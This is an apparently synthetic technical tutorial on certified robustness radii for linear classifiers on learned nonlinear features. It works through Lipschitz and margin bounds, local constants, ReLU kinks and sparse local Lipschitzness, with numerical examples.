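# Robustness certificates for linear classifiers on learned nonlinear features

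## Linear classifiers on learned features and what a robustness certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate proves that no change to a particular input within a stated distance can alter the classifier's predicted label. Interest in such guarantees grew after researchers discovered in the early 2010s that trained classifiers, including image classifiers, often change their answer when the input changes by too little for a person to notice. Tests against known attacks cannot show whether a new attack would succeed, but a certificate covers every perturbation within its distance, however it is produced.

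Many classifiers have two parts. An image network, for example, takes a photograph as a vector $x$ of $d$ pixel values. Its earlier layers turn the pixels into $p$ numbers, the features, and its last layer multiplies the features by a matrix to get one score per class. The label is the class with the highest score. With $\Phi$ for the feature map and $A$ for the matrix, the linear head, the model is

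$$h(x) = A\,\Phi(x), \qquad \hat y(x) = \arg\max_j\, [h(x)]_j .$$

The score of class $j$ is the inner product $a_j \cdot \Phi(x)$, where $a_j$ is row $j$ of $A$. Training determines both $A$ and $\Phi$. Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, study models of this form with several kinds of feature map. The simplest is a matrix, which makes the whole classifier linear. Another is sparse coding, which represents the input as a combination of a few columns of a learned dictionary. A third is a feedforward network of ReLU layers, each an affine map followed by a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

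The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. If a photograph scores 9.1 for "whale", 7.6 for "turtle" and less for every other class, the network predicts "whale" with a margin of 1.5. A larger margin suggests a more robust prediction, but how much more robust depends on how quickly the scores can change as the pixels change.

### Adversarial perturbations and their size

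An adversarial perturbation is a small vector $\delta$, chosen so that $x + \delta$ gets a different label from $x$. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a picture that a network labels "whale" and a barely altered copy that it labels "turtle". The paper's algorithm searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The perturbations it found averaged 0.27% and 0.19% of the image vector's length on two undefended networks for ImageNet photographs, and 20% on a small network for handwritten digits, so fragility varies a great deal with the task and the model.

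The length of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The Euclidean or $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of absolute changes, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. The choice of norm also affects which pixels a minimal attack changes. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) points out that minimal $\ell_\infty$ perturbations change every pixel a little, while minimal $\ell_1$ perturbations concentrate on a few. Norms below are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

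The scale of the inputs matters just as much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, explain that an $\ell_2$ perturbation of size 1 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255, a hundred pixels by 25 each, or a thousand pixels by 8 each. That is small for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, whose norm can reach 388 when each value runs from 0 to 1. Muthukumar and Sulam assume inputs of norm at most 1, so a perturbation of size 1 is as large as the largest input. Radii from different papers can be compared only after checking how each paper scales its inputs.

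### The certified radius

A certified radius at $x$ is a number $r(x) \ge 0$ with the property

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le r(x) \;\Longrightarrow\; \hat y(x+\delta) = \hat y(x).$$

Zero is always a valid certificate, so the aim is to prove as large a number as possible. No certificate can exceed the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, where the label changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks built to be certifiable, therefore describes this distance as the best possible certificate. For a nonlinear network, certificates that take little compute are usually smaller than this distance.

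An attack finds a perturbation that changes the label, and the size of that perturbation is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) treats certificates and attacks as giving lower and upper bounds on the minimum distortion. If a certificate gives 0.3 and an attack succeeds at 0.9, the true distance is between the two. A failed attack does not prove that the classifier is robust, and Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had resisted earlier ones.

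Verification checks robustness at a radius the user has fixed in advance and returns yes, no (with a counterexample) or unknown. A verifier that never returns "unknown" would also yield certificates if the user repeatedly halved the candidate radius, but Brau and colleagues note that this complete form of verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one and certifies only the new one. The new classifier returns the label that the original gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. A program can only estimate the label frequencies by sampling, so its certificate holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Cohen and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.001$ and 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

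### The exact radius of a linear classifier

When $\Phi(x) = x$, the distance to the boundary has a closed formula. Let $c$ be the predicted class and $j$ any other class, and write the gap between their scores as $g_j(x) = (a_c - a_j)\cdot x$. A perturbation changes the gap to

$$g_j(x+\delta) = g_j(x) + (a_c - a_j)\cdot\delta \;\ge\; g_j(x) - \|a_c - a_j\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2 ,$$

where the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. Class $j$ therefore cannot overtake $c$ while $\|\delta\|_2$ stays below $g_j(x)/\|a_c-a_j\|_2$. The inequality becomes an equality when $\delta$ points straight against $a_c - a_j$, so a perturbation of exactly that size does bring the two scores level. Taking the smallest value over all competitors gives the distance to the boundary:

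$$d(x) = \min_{j \ne c} \frac{(a_c - a_j)\cdot x}{\|a_c - a_j\|_2}.$$

With two classes, this is the margin divided by the norm of the difference between the two weight vectors. Adding a constant to each class score would change only the numerators. The inputs that receive label $c$ form a polyhedron, and the formula gives the distance to its nearest face.

A certificate must use the minimum distance over all other classes because the class with the second-highest score may not have the nearest boundary. For the input $x = (2, 1)$ and three classes with weight vectors $a_1 = (2,1)$, $a_2 = (1,2)$ and $a_3 = (-1,5)$, the scores are 5, 4 and 3, so the classifier predicts class 1. Class 2 scores only 1 lower, and the distance to its boundary with class 1 is $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$. Class 3 scores 2 lower than class 1, but $a_1 - a_3 = (3,-4)$ has norm 5, so the distance to that boundary is only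 $2/5 = 0.4$. The perturbation $(-0.24,\ 0.32)$ has norm 0.4 and moves the input to $(1.76,\ 1.32)$, where classes 1 and 3 both score 4.84 and class 2 scores 4.40. Every radius below 0.4 is therefore certified, and no radius above 0.4 is. At exactly 0.4, the label depends on how the classifier breaks ties.

For perturbations measured in other norms, Hölder's inequality replaces Cauchy–Schwarz. If the attacker's limit is on $\|\delta\|_p$, the denominator becomes the dual norm $\|a_c-a_j\|_q$, with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. This is the $\ell_1$ norm of the weight difference for an $\ell_\infty$ limit, and its largest absolute entry for an $\ell_1$ limit. In the example, the distances are $2/7 \approx 0.29$ in $\ell_\infty$ and $2/4 = 0.5$ in $\ell_1$, with class 3 the nearest competitor in both cases. Hein and Andriushchenko show that their general guarantee for differentiable classifiers reduces to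 this formula in the linear case and is then tight. They also give a refinement for inputs confined to a box, such as pixel values. Some of the perturbations covered by the plain formula would leave the box, so the true distance can be larger, but the formula is still a valid lower bound.

### What a nonlinear feature map changes

The derivation also works with $\Phi(x)$ in place of $x$, but the result is then a distance in feature space. It measures how far the feature vector would have to move before another class's score equaled that of the predicted class. An attacker changes the pixels, however, and the formula does not account for how far a given change in pixels moves the features.

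The linear formula can fail even with one input and two features. Let $\Phi(x) = (1,\ 10\max\{0, x - 0.5\})$, and let the first feature be the score of class 1 and the second the score of class 2. The inputs $x = 0$ and $x = -5$ have the same features, $(1, 0)$, and the same margin, 1. The label changes at $x = 0.6$, which is 0.6 away from the first input and 5.6 away from the second, so no formula that uses only the features and the head can return both distances. The linear formula returns $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$ for both. At $x = 0$, it would therefore certify perturbations between 0.6 and 0.71 that change the label.

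When $\Phi$ is nonlinear, the region that receives a given label is generally no longer a polyhedron. Hein and Andriushchenko note that finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label is then typically a non-convex problem and so intractable. DeepFool approximates the classifier near the current point by a linear one, takes the step given by the linear formula, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that this greedy procedure need not find the minimum, so it produces an attack, whose size is an upper bound on that minimum. A lower bound requires a limit on how fast $\Phi$ can change, such as a Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the recent literature on this subject.

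### What lies outside the guarantee

A certified radius guarantees that the predicted label stays the same throughout the ball, whether or not that label is correct. If the network misclassifies a whale as a turtle, the certificate guarantees the same mistake for every point in the ball. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same label with the same confidence. It certifies every input but is useless. They also observe that an input someone has already tampered with can be certified. Tampered inputs often lie close to a decision boundary, so they may tend to have smaller radii. Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic with no theory behind it, so a large radius is not evidence that an input is clean.

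They conclude that certificates may at present offer more "security theater" than security, and add that published radii can help an attacker by showing where not to search. They agree that the prediction does not change if the attacker is limited to the certified ball. They object to deployers who take the word "guarantee" to cover more than that, and this objection seems fair to me.

The ball can also have the wrong shape. Cullen and colleagues mention rotations and translations, which norm bounds are unlikely to cover. For example, if a 28 × 28 image consists of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting them sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. A person would hardly see the difference, but the perturbation has $\ell_2$ norm 28, which is larger than any ordinary certified radius. The definition also doesn't cover other kinds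 of attack, such as tampering with the training data.

A ball can also be too large. Suppose the nearest inputs with a different true label are at distance $\varepsilon^*$ from a given input. A classifier that keeps its prediction constant over a larger ball around that input must be wrong somewhere inside it, as *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) illustrates. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses the term "invariance-based adversarial examples" for points where the true class changes but the prediction does not. Larger radii are therefore desirable only up to $\varepsilon^*$, which we cannot determine from the model alone.

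### Robustness over a whole data set

To judge a classifier on many inputs one has to bring the true label $y$ back in. Let $\ell(h,(x,y))$ be a loss, and let the adversary's budget $\nu$ be the largest norm of perturbation that the attacker may use. The robust loss is the worst loss within the budget, and the robust risk is its expected value over the unknown distribution of the data:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(h,(x,y)) = \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \nu} \ell(h,(x+\delta,\,y)), \qquad R_{\mathrm{rob}}(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(h,(x,y))\big].$$

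The average of the robust loss over the $m$ training examples is the empirical robust risk.

Muthukumar and Sulam use two losses. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The margin loss also penalises correct predictions whose margin is below a chosen threshold $\gamma$. It depends on the true class's score minus the highest other score, which equals the margin when the prediction is right and is negative when it is wrong. The loss is 1 when this difference is zero or less, and falls linearly to 0 as the difference rises to $\gamma$.

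In the three-class example, suppose class 1 is the true label and $\gamma = 2$. Without an attack, the margin loss is $1 - 1/2 = 0.5$. With a budget of $\nu = 0.2$, the attacker can cut class 1's lead over class 2 to 0.72 and its lead over class 3 to 1.0. The robust margin loss is therefore $1 - 0.72/2 = 0.64$, while the robust zero-one loss is still 0 because 0.2 is below the boundary distance of 0.4. At $\nu = 0.5$, class 3 can overtake class 1, and both robust losses are 1.

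Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which it has a certified radius of at least $r$. With ten equally frequent classes, a constant classifier certifies every input but has a certified accuracy of only 10% at every radius, because it misclassifies the rest. Certified accuracy never increases as $r$ grows. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported ImageNet certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 for a smoothed classifier with 67% ordinary accuracy, and 12% at radius 3 for one with 44% ordinary accuracy. These figures are approximate because each certificate holds with high probability, not certainty.

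Certificates give an upper bound on the robust zero-one error on a test set, and attacks give a lower bound. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 inputs correctly, 60 of those have a certified radius of at least $\nu$, and an attack with budget $\nu$ succeeds on 10 of the other 20 correctly classified inputs. The error under the best possible attack is then at least 30%, from the 20 mistakes and the 10 successful attacks, and at most 40%, because 60 inputs are certified.

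Two questions remain for models of the form $A\Phi(x)$. The first, which Muthukumar and Sulam call certified robustness, is how large a radius one can prove around a single input $x$ when $\Phi$ is nonlinear and the exact distance to the decision boundary is too hard to compute. The second, which they call robust generalisation, is how far the robust risk on new data can exceed the robust risk on the $m$ training examples. This gap needs a bound because training fits $A$ and $\Phi$ to those examples, so a low robust risk on them could be an accident of the fit.

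## Certified radii from global and local Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant of the feature map turns the linear formula's distance in feature space into a distance between inputs. It is a number $L$ such that

$$\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|x' - x\|_2 \quad\text{for all } x, x'.$$

If the feature map has Lipschitz constant $L = 3$, a perturbation of size 0.1 moves the features by at most 0.3. Any larger constant is also valid, but it gives a smaller certified radius.

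### The margin-over-Lipschitz theorem

Let $c$ again be the predicted class, and let $g_j(x) = (a_c - a_j)\cdot\Phi(x)$ be its lead over class $j$. The theorem is that no perturbation smaller than

$$r(x) = \min_{j\ne c}\frac{g_j(x)}{L\,\|a_c-a_j\|_2}$$

changes the label. The proof adds one step to the argument for linear classifiers. Because the head is linear, the lead after a perturbation $\delta$ is

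$$g_j(x+\delta) = g_j(x) + (a_c-a_j)\cdot\big(\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\big).$$

Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the last term by the length of the feature change, and the Lipschitz constant bounds that length by the size of the perturbation:

$$g_j(x+\delta) \;\ge\; g_j(x) - \|a_c-a_j\|_2\,\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|_2 \;\ge\; g_j(x) - L\,\|a_c-a_j\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The right-hand side is positive when $\|\delta\|_2 < g_j(x)/(L\|a_c-a_j\|_2)$. Class $c$ keeps the highest score if this holds for every competitor $j$, so the certified radius is the minimum of these bounds over $j$.

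In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) give this result for networks whose last layer is fully connected. They apply it to the scores before the softmax converts them into probabilities. Neither $L$ nor the norms $\|a_c-a_j\|_2$ depend on the input, so a program can compute them once and then certify each new input with one evaluation of the network.

When $\Phi(x) = x$ and $L = 1$, the theorem gives the exact distance to the decision boundary of a linear classifier. For a nonlinear map, either inequality can be strict. The first is an equality only if the change in features points directly opposite to $a_c - a_j$, and the second only if the size of that change is $L$ times the size of the perturbation. If no perturbation meets both conditions, the certified radius is smaller than the true distance.

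The radius does not depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the whole head by 10 multiplies both the margin and every $\|a_c-a_j\|_2$ by 10. A large margin is therefore evidence of robustness only if it is large relative to the weights and $L$.

The map $\Phi(x) = (1,\ 10\max\{0, x-0.5\})$, for which the linear formula failed, has global Lipschitz constant $L = 10$. When the features themselves are the scores, $\|a_1-a_2\|_2 = \sqrt2$ and the margin is 1 at both $x=0$ and $x=-5$. Since $L$ is also the same for every input, the theorem certifies the same radius at both points, $1/(10\sqrt2) \approx 0.071$. This radius is valid, unlike the 0.71 from the linear formula, but the true distances to the decision boundary are 0.6 and 5.6.

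For an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the proof needs a constant that bounds the Euclidean change in the features in terms of the $\ell_\infty$ change in the input. Luo and colleagues define such mixed constants for any pair of norms. The ordinary $L$ also gives a valid $\ell_\infty$ certificate, because $\|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_\infty$, but the radius is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$, which is 28 for an image of 28 × 28 pixels.

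### The constant for the head

Muthukumar and Sulam use twice the operator norm of the head in place of the pairwise norm $\|a_c-a_j\|_2$. With a global Lipschitz constant, their certificate is

$$r_{2\|A\|}(x) = \frac{\min_{j\ne c} g_j(x)}{2\,\|A\|_2\,L}.$$

This is always smaller than the pairwise certificate by a factor of at least $\sqrt2$. To see why, let $e_j$ be the vector with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Then $a_c - a_j = A^{\top}(e_c - e_j)$, and $e_c-e_j$ has length $\sqrt2$, so

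$$\|a_c-a_j\|_2 \le \sqrt2\,\|A\|_2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{g_j(x)}{L\,\|a_c-a_j\|_2} \;\ge\; \frac{g_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L\,\|A\|_2} \;\ge\; \sqrt2\; r_{2\|A\|}(x).$$

The factor of 2 arises because Muthukumar and Sulam bound the change in the margin by twice the norm of the change in the score vector. They state this bound for a general $\ell_p$ norm, and it holds for all of them, but only $\ell_\infty$ requires a constant as large as 2. If one score falls by 1 and another rises by 1, the margin can shrink by 2, while the change has $\ell_\infty$ norm 1 and Euclidean norm $\sqrt2$. The margin shrinks by at most $\sqrt2$ times the Euclidean norm of the change. Tsuzuku and colleagues accordingly use $\sqrt2$ in a version of their certificate based on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, and Brau and colleagues give the general constant as $2^{1/q}$, where $1/p+1/q=1$.

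The loss can be much larger than a factor of $\sqrt2$. Adding the same vector to every row of $A$ raises all the scores by the same amount, so the leads and labels don't change. The pairwise norms also stay the same, but $\|A\|_2$ can grow without limit. For example, the head with rows $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ has operator norm 1. Adding $(10,10)$ to both rows gives $(11,10)$ and $(10,11)$, with operator norm 21, so the certificate with $2\|A\|_2$ becomes 21 times smaller. Since the pairwise norms take very little computation, there is little reason to use $2\|A\|_2$ in practice.

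### Bounding the Lipschitz constant layer by layer

The theorem needs a valid $L$, and finding the smallest one for a deep network is hard. The usual shortcut is to bound each layer separately and multiply. If $f$ has constant $L_1$ and $g$ has constant $L_2$, then

$$\|g(f(x'))-g(f(x))\|_2 \le L_2\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2 \le L_2L_1\,\|x'-x\|_2 .$$

The constant of an affine map $x\mapsto Wx+b$ is the operator norm $\|W\|_2$, which is the largest singular value of $W$. The bias cancels when one subtracts two outputs. ReLU has constant 1 because it never increases the difference between two numbers. A feature map made of $K$ ReLU layers therefore satisfies

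$$L \le \prod_{k=1}^{K}\|W^k\|_2 .$$

Tsuzuku and colleagues add rules for other ways of combining layers. If two maps have Lipschitz constants $L_1$ and $L_2$, their sum has constant at most $L_1+L_2$, and concatenating their outputs gives a map with constant at most $\sqrt{L_1^2+L_2^2}$.

Programs often estimate $\|W\|_2$ by power iteration, which starts from a random vector and repeatedly applies $W$ and its transpose, rescaling the result each time. The estimates approach the true norm from below, so stopping too early makes $L$ too small and may make the certified radius too large. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore supplement the estimate with a bound on its error that holds with a stated probability. They also mention singular value decomposition as an accurate alternative.

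The product bound is exact only if some change in the input is stretched by the maximum factor in every layer. This rarely happens. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has operator norm 10, so the product bound is 100, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

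*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses several causes of the overestimate. One is that activation functions can block a signal that the weight matrices would amplify. In the paper's example, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$ and $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$. The product bound is $10^6$, but $y$ is never negative, so $z$ is always zero and the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

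Biases also affect a network's Lipschitz constant, although they do not affect the constant of any single layer. For example, suppose a network has one input, 100 ReLU neurons with input weight 1, and one output that adds half of the neurons and subtracts the other half. Both weight matrices have norm 10, so the product bound is 100. If all the biases are equal, the two halves cancel and the output is constant. If the biases make all the added neurons switch on before any of the subtracted ones, the slope reaches 50. The product bound is 100 in both cases because it does not depend on the biases. Kuang and colleagues prove that this kind of gap exists for networks of any width.

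The product bound also depends on how the network's weights are scaled. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 5 and dividing its outgoing weights by 5 leaves the function unchanged, but it can change the operator norms of both layers. Rescaling neurons can make the product bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large, while a good choice of scales can reduce it. On a three-layer network for handwritten digits, a search over rescalings reduced the product bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A method based on semidefinite programming, which uses the fact that the slope of a ReLU is between 0 and 1, gave a bound of 17.88 in almost five minutes. Using 17.88 instead of 26.78 would make every certified radius 1.5 times as large.

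The overestimate in that case was fairly mild, at least relative to the semidefinite bound, which may itself be too high. Kuang and colleagues cite earlier measurements of looseness ranging from a factor of 100 to more than $10^{20}$. At the upper end, the certified radius is effectively zero. This changes if training penalises the product bound or forces every layer to have Lipschitz constant 1, because the weights can then adapt to the bound.

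### A network with three neurons

A network small enough to check by hand shows where a global certificate loses its size. Let the input be $x = (0.8, 0.6)$, and let the feature map and head be

$$\Phi(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx),\qquad W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\-3&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer has no bias. Multiplying by $W$ gives $(0.8, 0.6, -2.4)$, and ReLU replaces the negative entry with zero, so the features are $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$. The scores are 0.8 and 0.6, so the network predicts class 1 with a margin of 0.2.

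The third neuron switches on only when $x_1$ is negative, at least 0.8 away from $x$. Within that distance the neuron is off, and the lead of class 1 is $x_1 - x_2$. The nearest point where this lead reaches zero is $(0.7, 0.7)$, so the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is $0.2/\sqrt2 \approx 0.141$.

For the certificates, $W^{\top}W$ is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and so $\|W\|_2 = \sqrt{10}$. The matrix $AA^{\top}$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and so $\|A\|_2=\sqrt3$. The difference of the rows of the head is $(1,-1,-2)$, with norm $\sqrt6$. Each certificate is the margin divided by a bound on how fast the lead can change:

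| Bound on the rate of change of the lead | Value | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| $2\,\lVert A\rVert_2\,\lVert W\rVert_2$ | 10.95 | 0.018 |
| $\lVert a_1-a_2\rVert_2\,\lVert W\rVert_2$ | 7.75 | 0.026 |
| $\lVert a_1-a_2\rVert_2$ times the smallest valid $L$ | 7.35 | 0.027 |
| smallest Lipschitz constant of the lead itself | 6.08 | 0.033 |

The pairwise norm improves the radius by a factor of exactly $\sqrt2$ in this example, but the radius is still 5.5 times smaller than the true distance. The next row replaces $\|W\|_2$ with the true Lipschitz constant of $\Phi$, which is 3, slightly below $\sqrt{10}$ because the first and third neurons are never on at the same time. The last row treats the head and the features as a single function. Where $x_1$ is negative and $x_2$ is positive, the lead of class 1 is $6x_1 - x_2$, and its gradient has norm $\sqrt{37}\approx 6.08$.

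No global Lipschitz constant can certify a radius larger than 0.033, because the lead changes at a rate of 6.08 somewhere in the input space. That place is more than five times as far from $x$ as the decision boundary is. A certificate can get closer to 0.141 only if its Lipschitz constant is computed over a region that excludes that place.

### Local constants

Suppose that the Lipschitz inequality holds with a smaller constant $l$ near $x$. More precisely, let

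$$\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|_2 \le l\,\|\delta\|_2 \quad\text{whenever } \|\delta\|_2\le\rho .$$

Here $\rho$ is the local radius and $l$ is the local scale. The inequality compares $x$ with the points around it, and it need not hold between two other points of the ball. The proof of the theorem never uses more than this, so it goes through unchanged for perturbations of size at most $\rho$. For larger perturbations it gives nothing. The certificate is therefore the smaller of two numbers:

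$$r(x) = \min\left\{\rho,\ \min_{j\ne c}\frac{g_j(x)}{l\,\|a_c-a_j\|_2}\right\}.$$

The map with the kink at 0.5 shows why the cap is necessary. At $x = 0$ the features are constant up to a distance of 0.5, so $l = 0$ is a valid scale for $\rho=0.5$, and the certificate would be infinite without the cap. The cap reduces it to 0.5, which is about seven times the global value of 0.071.

A larger ball can give a still larger certificate, even though the scale rises. With $\rho = 0.57$, the features move by at most 0.7, so the scale is $0.7/0.57\approx1.23$. The margin then allows a radius of 0.576, but the certificate is capped at $\rho$, so it is 0.57. With $\rho=0.6$, the scale is 1.67 and the margin allows only 0.42. The best $\rho$ is the point where the radius allowed by the margin drops below $\rho$. At $x=-5$, the same calculation gives 5.57, so the local certificate, unlike the global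 one, distinguishes the two inputs.

This approach goes back to Hein and Andriushchenko, who presented their 2017 theorem as the first formal guarantee for individual inputs. *Designing Adversarially Resilient Classifiers using Resilient Feature Engineering* (2018) also credits them with the first formal guarantees. They work with the gradients of the class scores $f_j$ and make no distinction between features and head. The lead over class $j$ is now $g_j = f_c - f_j$. For perturbations measured in the $\ell_p$ norm, with $1/p+1/q=1$, let $G_j(R)$ be the largest $q$-norm that the gradient of $g_j$ reaches in the ball of radius $R$ around $x$. The label cannot change while

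$$\|\delta\|_p \le \max_{R>0}\ \min\left\{R,\ \min_{j\ne c}\frac{g_j(x)}{G_j(R)}\right\}.$$

The proof uses the line segment from $x$ to $x+\delta$. The change in the lead $g_j$ between these points is the inner product of $\delta$ with the average gradient of $g_j$ along the segment. Hölder's inequality bounds the size of this change by $\|\delta\|_p$ times the average $q$-norm of the gradient, which is at most $G_j(R)$. The gradient bound applies only inside the ball, so the certified radius cannot exceed $R$. The argument works for every $R$, so we can choose the $R$ that gives the largest certified radius.

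For a model $A\Phi(x)$, the gradient of the lead is the transposed Jacobian of $\Phi$ times $a_c-a_j$. Its Euclidean norm is at most the operator norm of the Jacobian times $\|a_c-a_j\|_2$, so the gradient form is at least as good as the pairwise certificate if both bound derivatives over the same ball. It is exact in the three-neuron example, where the gradient of the lead is $(1,-1)$ everywhere within 0.5 of $x$ and the certified radius $0.2/\sqrt2\approx0.141$ equals the true distance. The sparse certificate of Muthukumar and Sulam also uses the fact that the third neuron stays off.

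Hein and Andriushchenko argue for local bounds because a good classifier's scores would ideally be almost constant over large regions and change sharply between them. A global constant reflects only the sharp transitions, so it stays large even for inputs deep inside a region. In their experiments with kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, the local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than global ones.

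Tsuzuku and colleagues found a much smaller gain. For a network trained without regularisation, they split the gap between certificate and attack into three factors. Replacing the product bound with an estimate of the true global constant would enlarge the radius by a factor of 39.9, and moving to a local constant would enlarge it by a further factor of only 1.13. The smallest perturbation that DeepFool found was 1.82 times the resulting radius. The two results differ partly because the global bound that Hein and Andriushchenko used as a baseline adds the constants of the two class scores separately, so some of their gain comes from treating the difference between the scores as one function. Tsuzuku and colleagues may also have underestimated the constants, because they used the largest gradients that a search could find. Still, the factor of 39.9 suggests that the product bound is the bigger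 problem for an ordinary deep network.

Local constants are harder to compute than the product bound. The largest gradient found by sampling the ball is not a valid upper bound, because sampling may miss a steeper point. For one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko instead bound the slope of each neuron. If a neuron has weight vector $u$, then $u\cdot y$ stays within $R\|u\|_2$ of $u\cdot x$ for all $y$ in the ball, which limits the slope of its activation function to an interval. They then combine the worst-case slopes, which is pessimistic because the neurons may not all reach them at the same point. They also note that the computation required grows rapidly with more layers. Kuang and colleagues point out that methods which propagate such intervals through a network become uninformative on large domains.

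### Inputs close to a ReLU kink

Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem assumes continuously differentiable scores, but ReLU has no derivative at zero, so they replace it with the smooth function $\frac1\alpha\log(1+e^{\alpha t})$, which approaches ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. Luo and colleagues describe another option, Clarke's generalised gradient, which at a kink includes the slopes on both sides and every slope between them.

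One might hope to avoid the problem by staying where the network is exactly linear. A neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ switches on or off at the hyperplane $w\cdot x+b=0$, whose distance from $x$ is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

For a single layer, the smallest of these distances is the radius of a ball in which no neuron switches, so the linear formula is exact there. In the three-neuron example, the nearest kink is 0.6 away, much farther than the decision boundary, so the formula gives the true distance to the boundary.

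This success depends on the kinks being far away. If we add a fourth neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.01\,x_1 - 0.00801)$, which contributes to the score of class 2 with weight 1, it is off at $x = (0.8, 0.6)$, so the features, scores and margin there are as before. It switches on at $x_1 = 0.801$, only 0.001 away, so a certificate confined to the linear region is now at most 0.001. The true distance to the decision boundary is still 0.141, because the nearest boundary point $(0.7,0.7)$ lies on the side where the new neuron is off. Moving the kink closer to $x$ would push the confined certificate towards zero and leave the true distance unchanged.

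Meanwhile, the function has hardly changed. When the fourth neuron is on, the gradient of the lead is $(0.99,-1)$ instead of $(1,-1)$, and its norm falls from 1.414 to 1.407. A local bound over a ball of radius 0.5 that allows for both gradients still certifies a radius of 0.141.

The effect of a kink depends on how much the slope changes there. When a neuron switches, the gradient of the lead jumps by $\|w\|_2$ times the absolute value of the neuron's entry in $a_c-a_j$. The jump is 0.01 for the fourth neuron and 6 for the third. The distance to the kink, by contrast, does not depend on the head.

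Wide layers weaken the confined certificate. If a layer has 1,000 neurons with kinks at distances spread evenly between 0 and 1, the nearest kink is typically about 0.001 away, however little that neuron affects the output. Muthukumar and Sulam therefore let neurons near a kink switch on or off, and they reduce the local radius only enough to keep a chosen set of other neurons at zero.

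## Sparse local Lipschitzness and the features that stay at zero

In the three-neuron network, the certificate with the pairwise norm is 0.026 instead of the true distance, 0.141, only because of the third neuron's weights. If we can prove that this neuron stays off near $x$, we can leave its weights out. Muthukumar and Sulam turn this idea into a condition on the feature map, which they call sparse local Lipschitzness. "Sparse" refers to feature vectors with many zeros, which are common in ReLU networks. For example, in a two-layer network that Muthukumar and Sulam trained on handwritten digits, at most half of the neurons in each layer were active for any validation image.

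### The definition

A feature map $\Phi$ is $s$-sparse local Lipschitz at $x$ if there are a set $I$ of $s$ features, a local radius $\rho \ge 0$ and a local scale $l \ge 0$ such that every $\tilde x$ with $\|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho$ satisfies

$$\|\Phi(\tilde x)-\Phi(x)\|_2 \le l\,\|\tilde x-x\|_2 \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi_i(\tilde x)=\Phi_i(x)=0 \ \text{ for all } i\in I .$$

The inequality is the local Lipschitz condition from the previous section. The new part is the stable inactive set $I$, whose features are zero at every point of the ball, including $x$. The size $s$ of $I$ is the sparsity level.

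The sparsity level $s$ counts zeros, although many papers call a vector $s$-sparse when it has at most $s$ non-zero entries. It doesn't have to count all of them. If 300 features are zero at $x$, then $s$ can be any whole number from 0 to 300, and each choice has its own radius $\rho(x,s)$ and scale $l(x,s)$. For $s$ above 300, Muthukumar and Sulam set the radius to zero and the scale to infinity, which makes the certificate zero.

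The same features must stay at zero throughout the ball. For example, at every scalar input $x$, at least one of the features $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-0.1)$ is zero. But in a ball of radius 0.5 around $x=0$, the first is positive above 0.1 and the second is positive below $-0.1$, so neither is zero throughout the ball. For $s=1$, the largest possible local radius at $x=0$ is 0.1.

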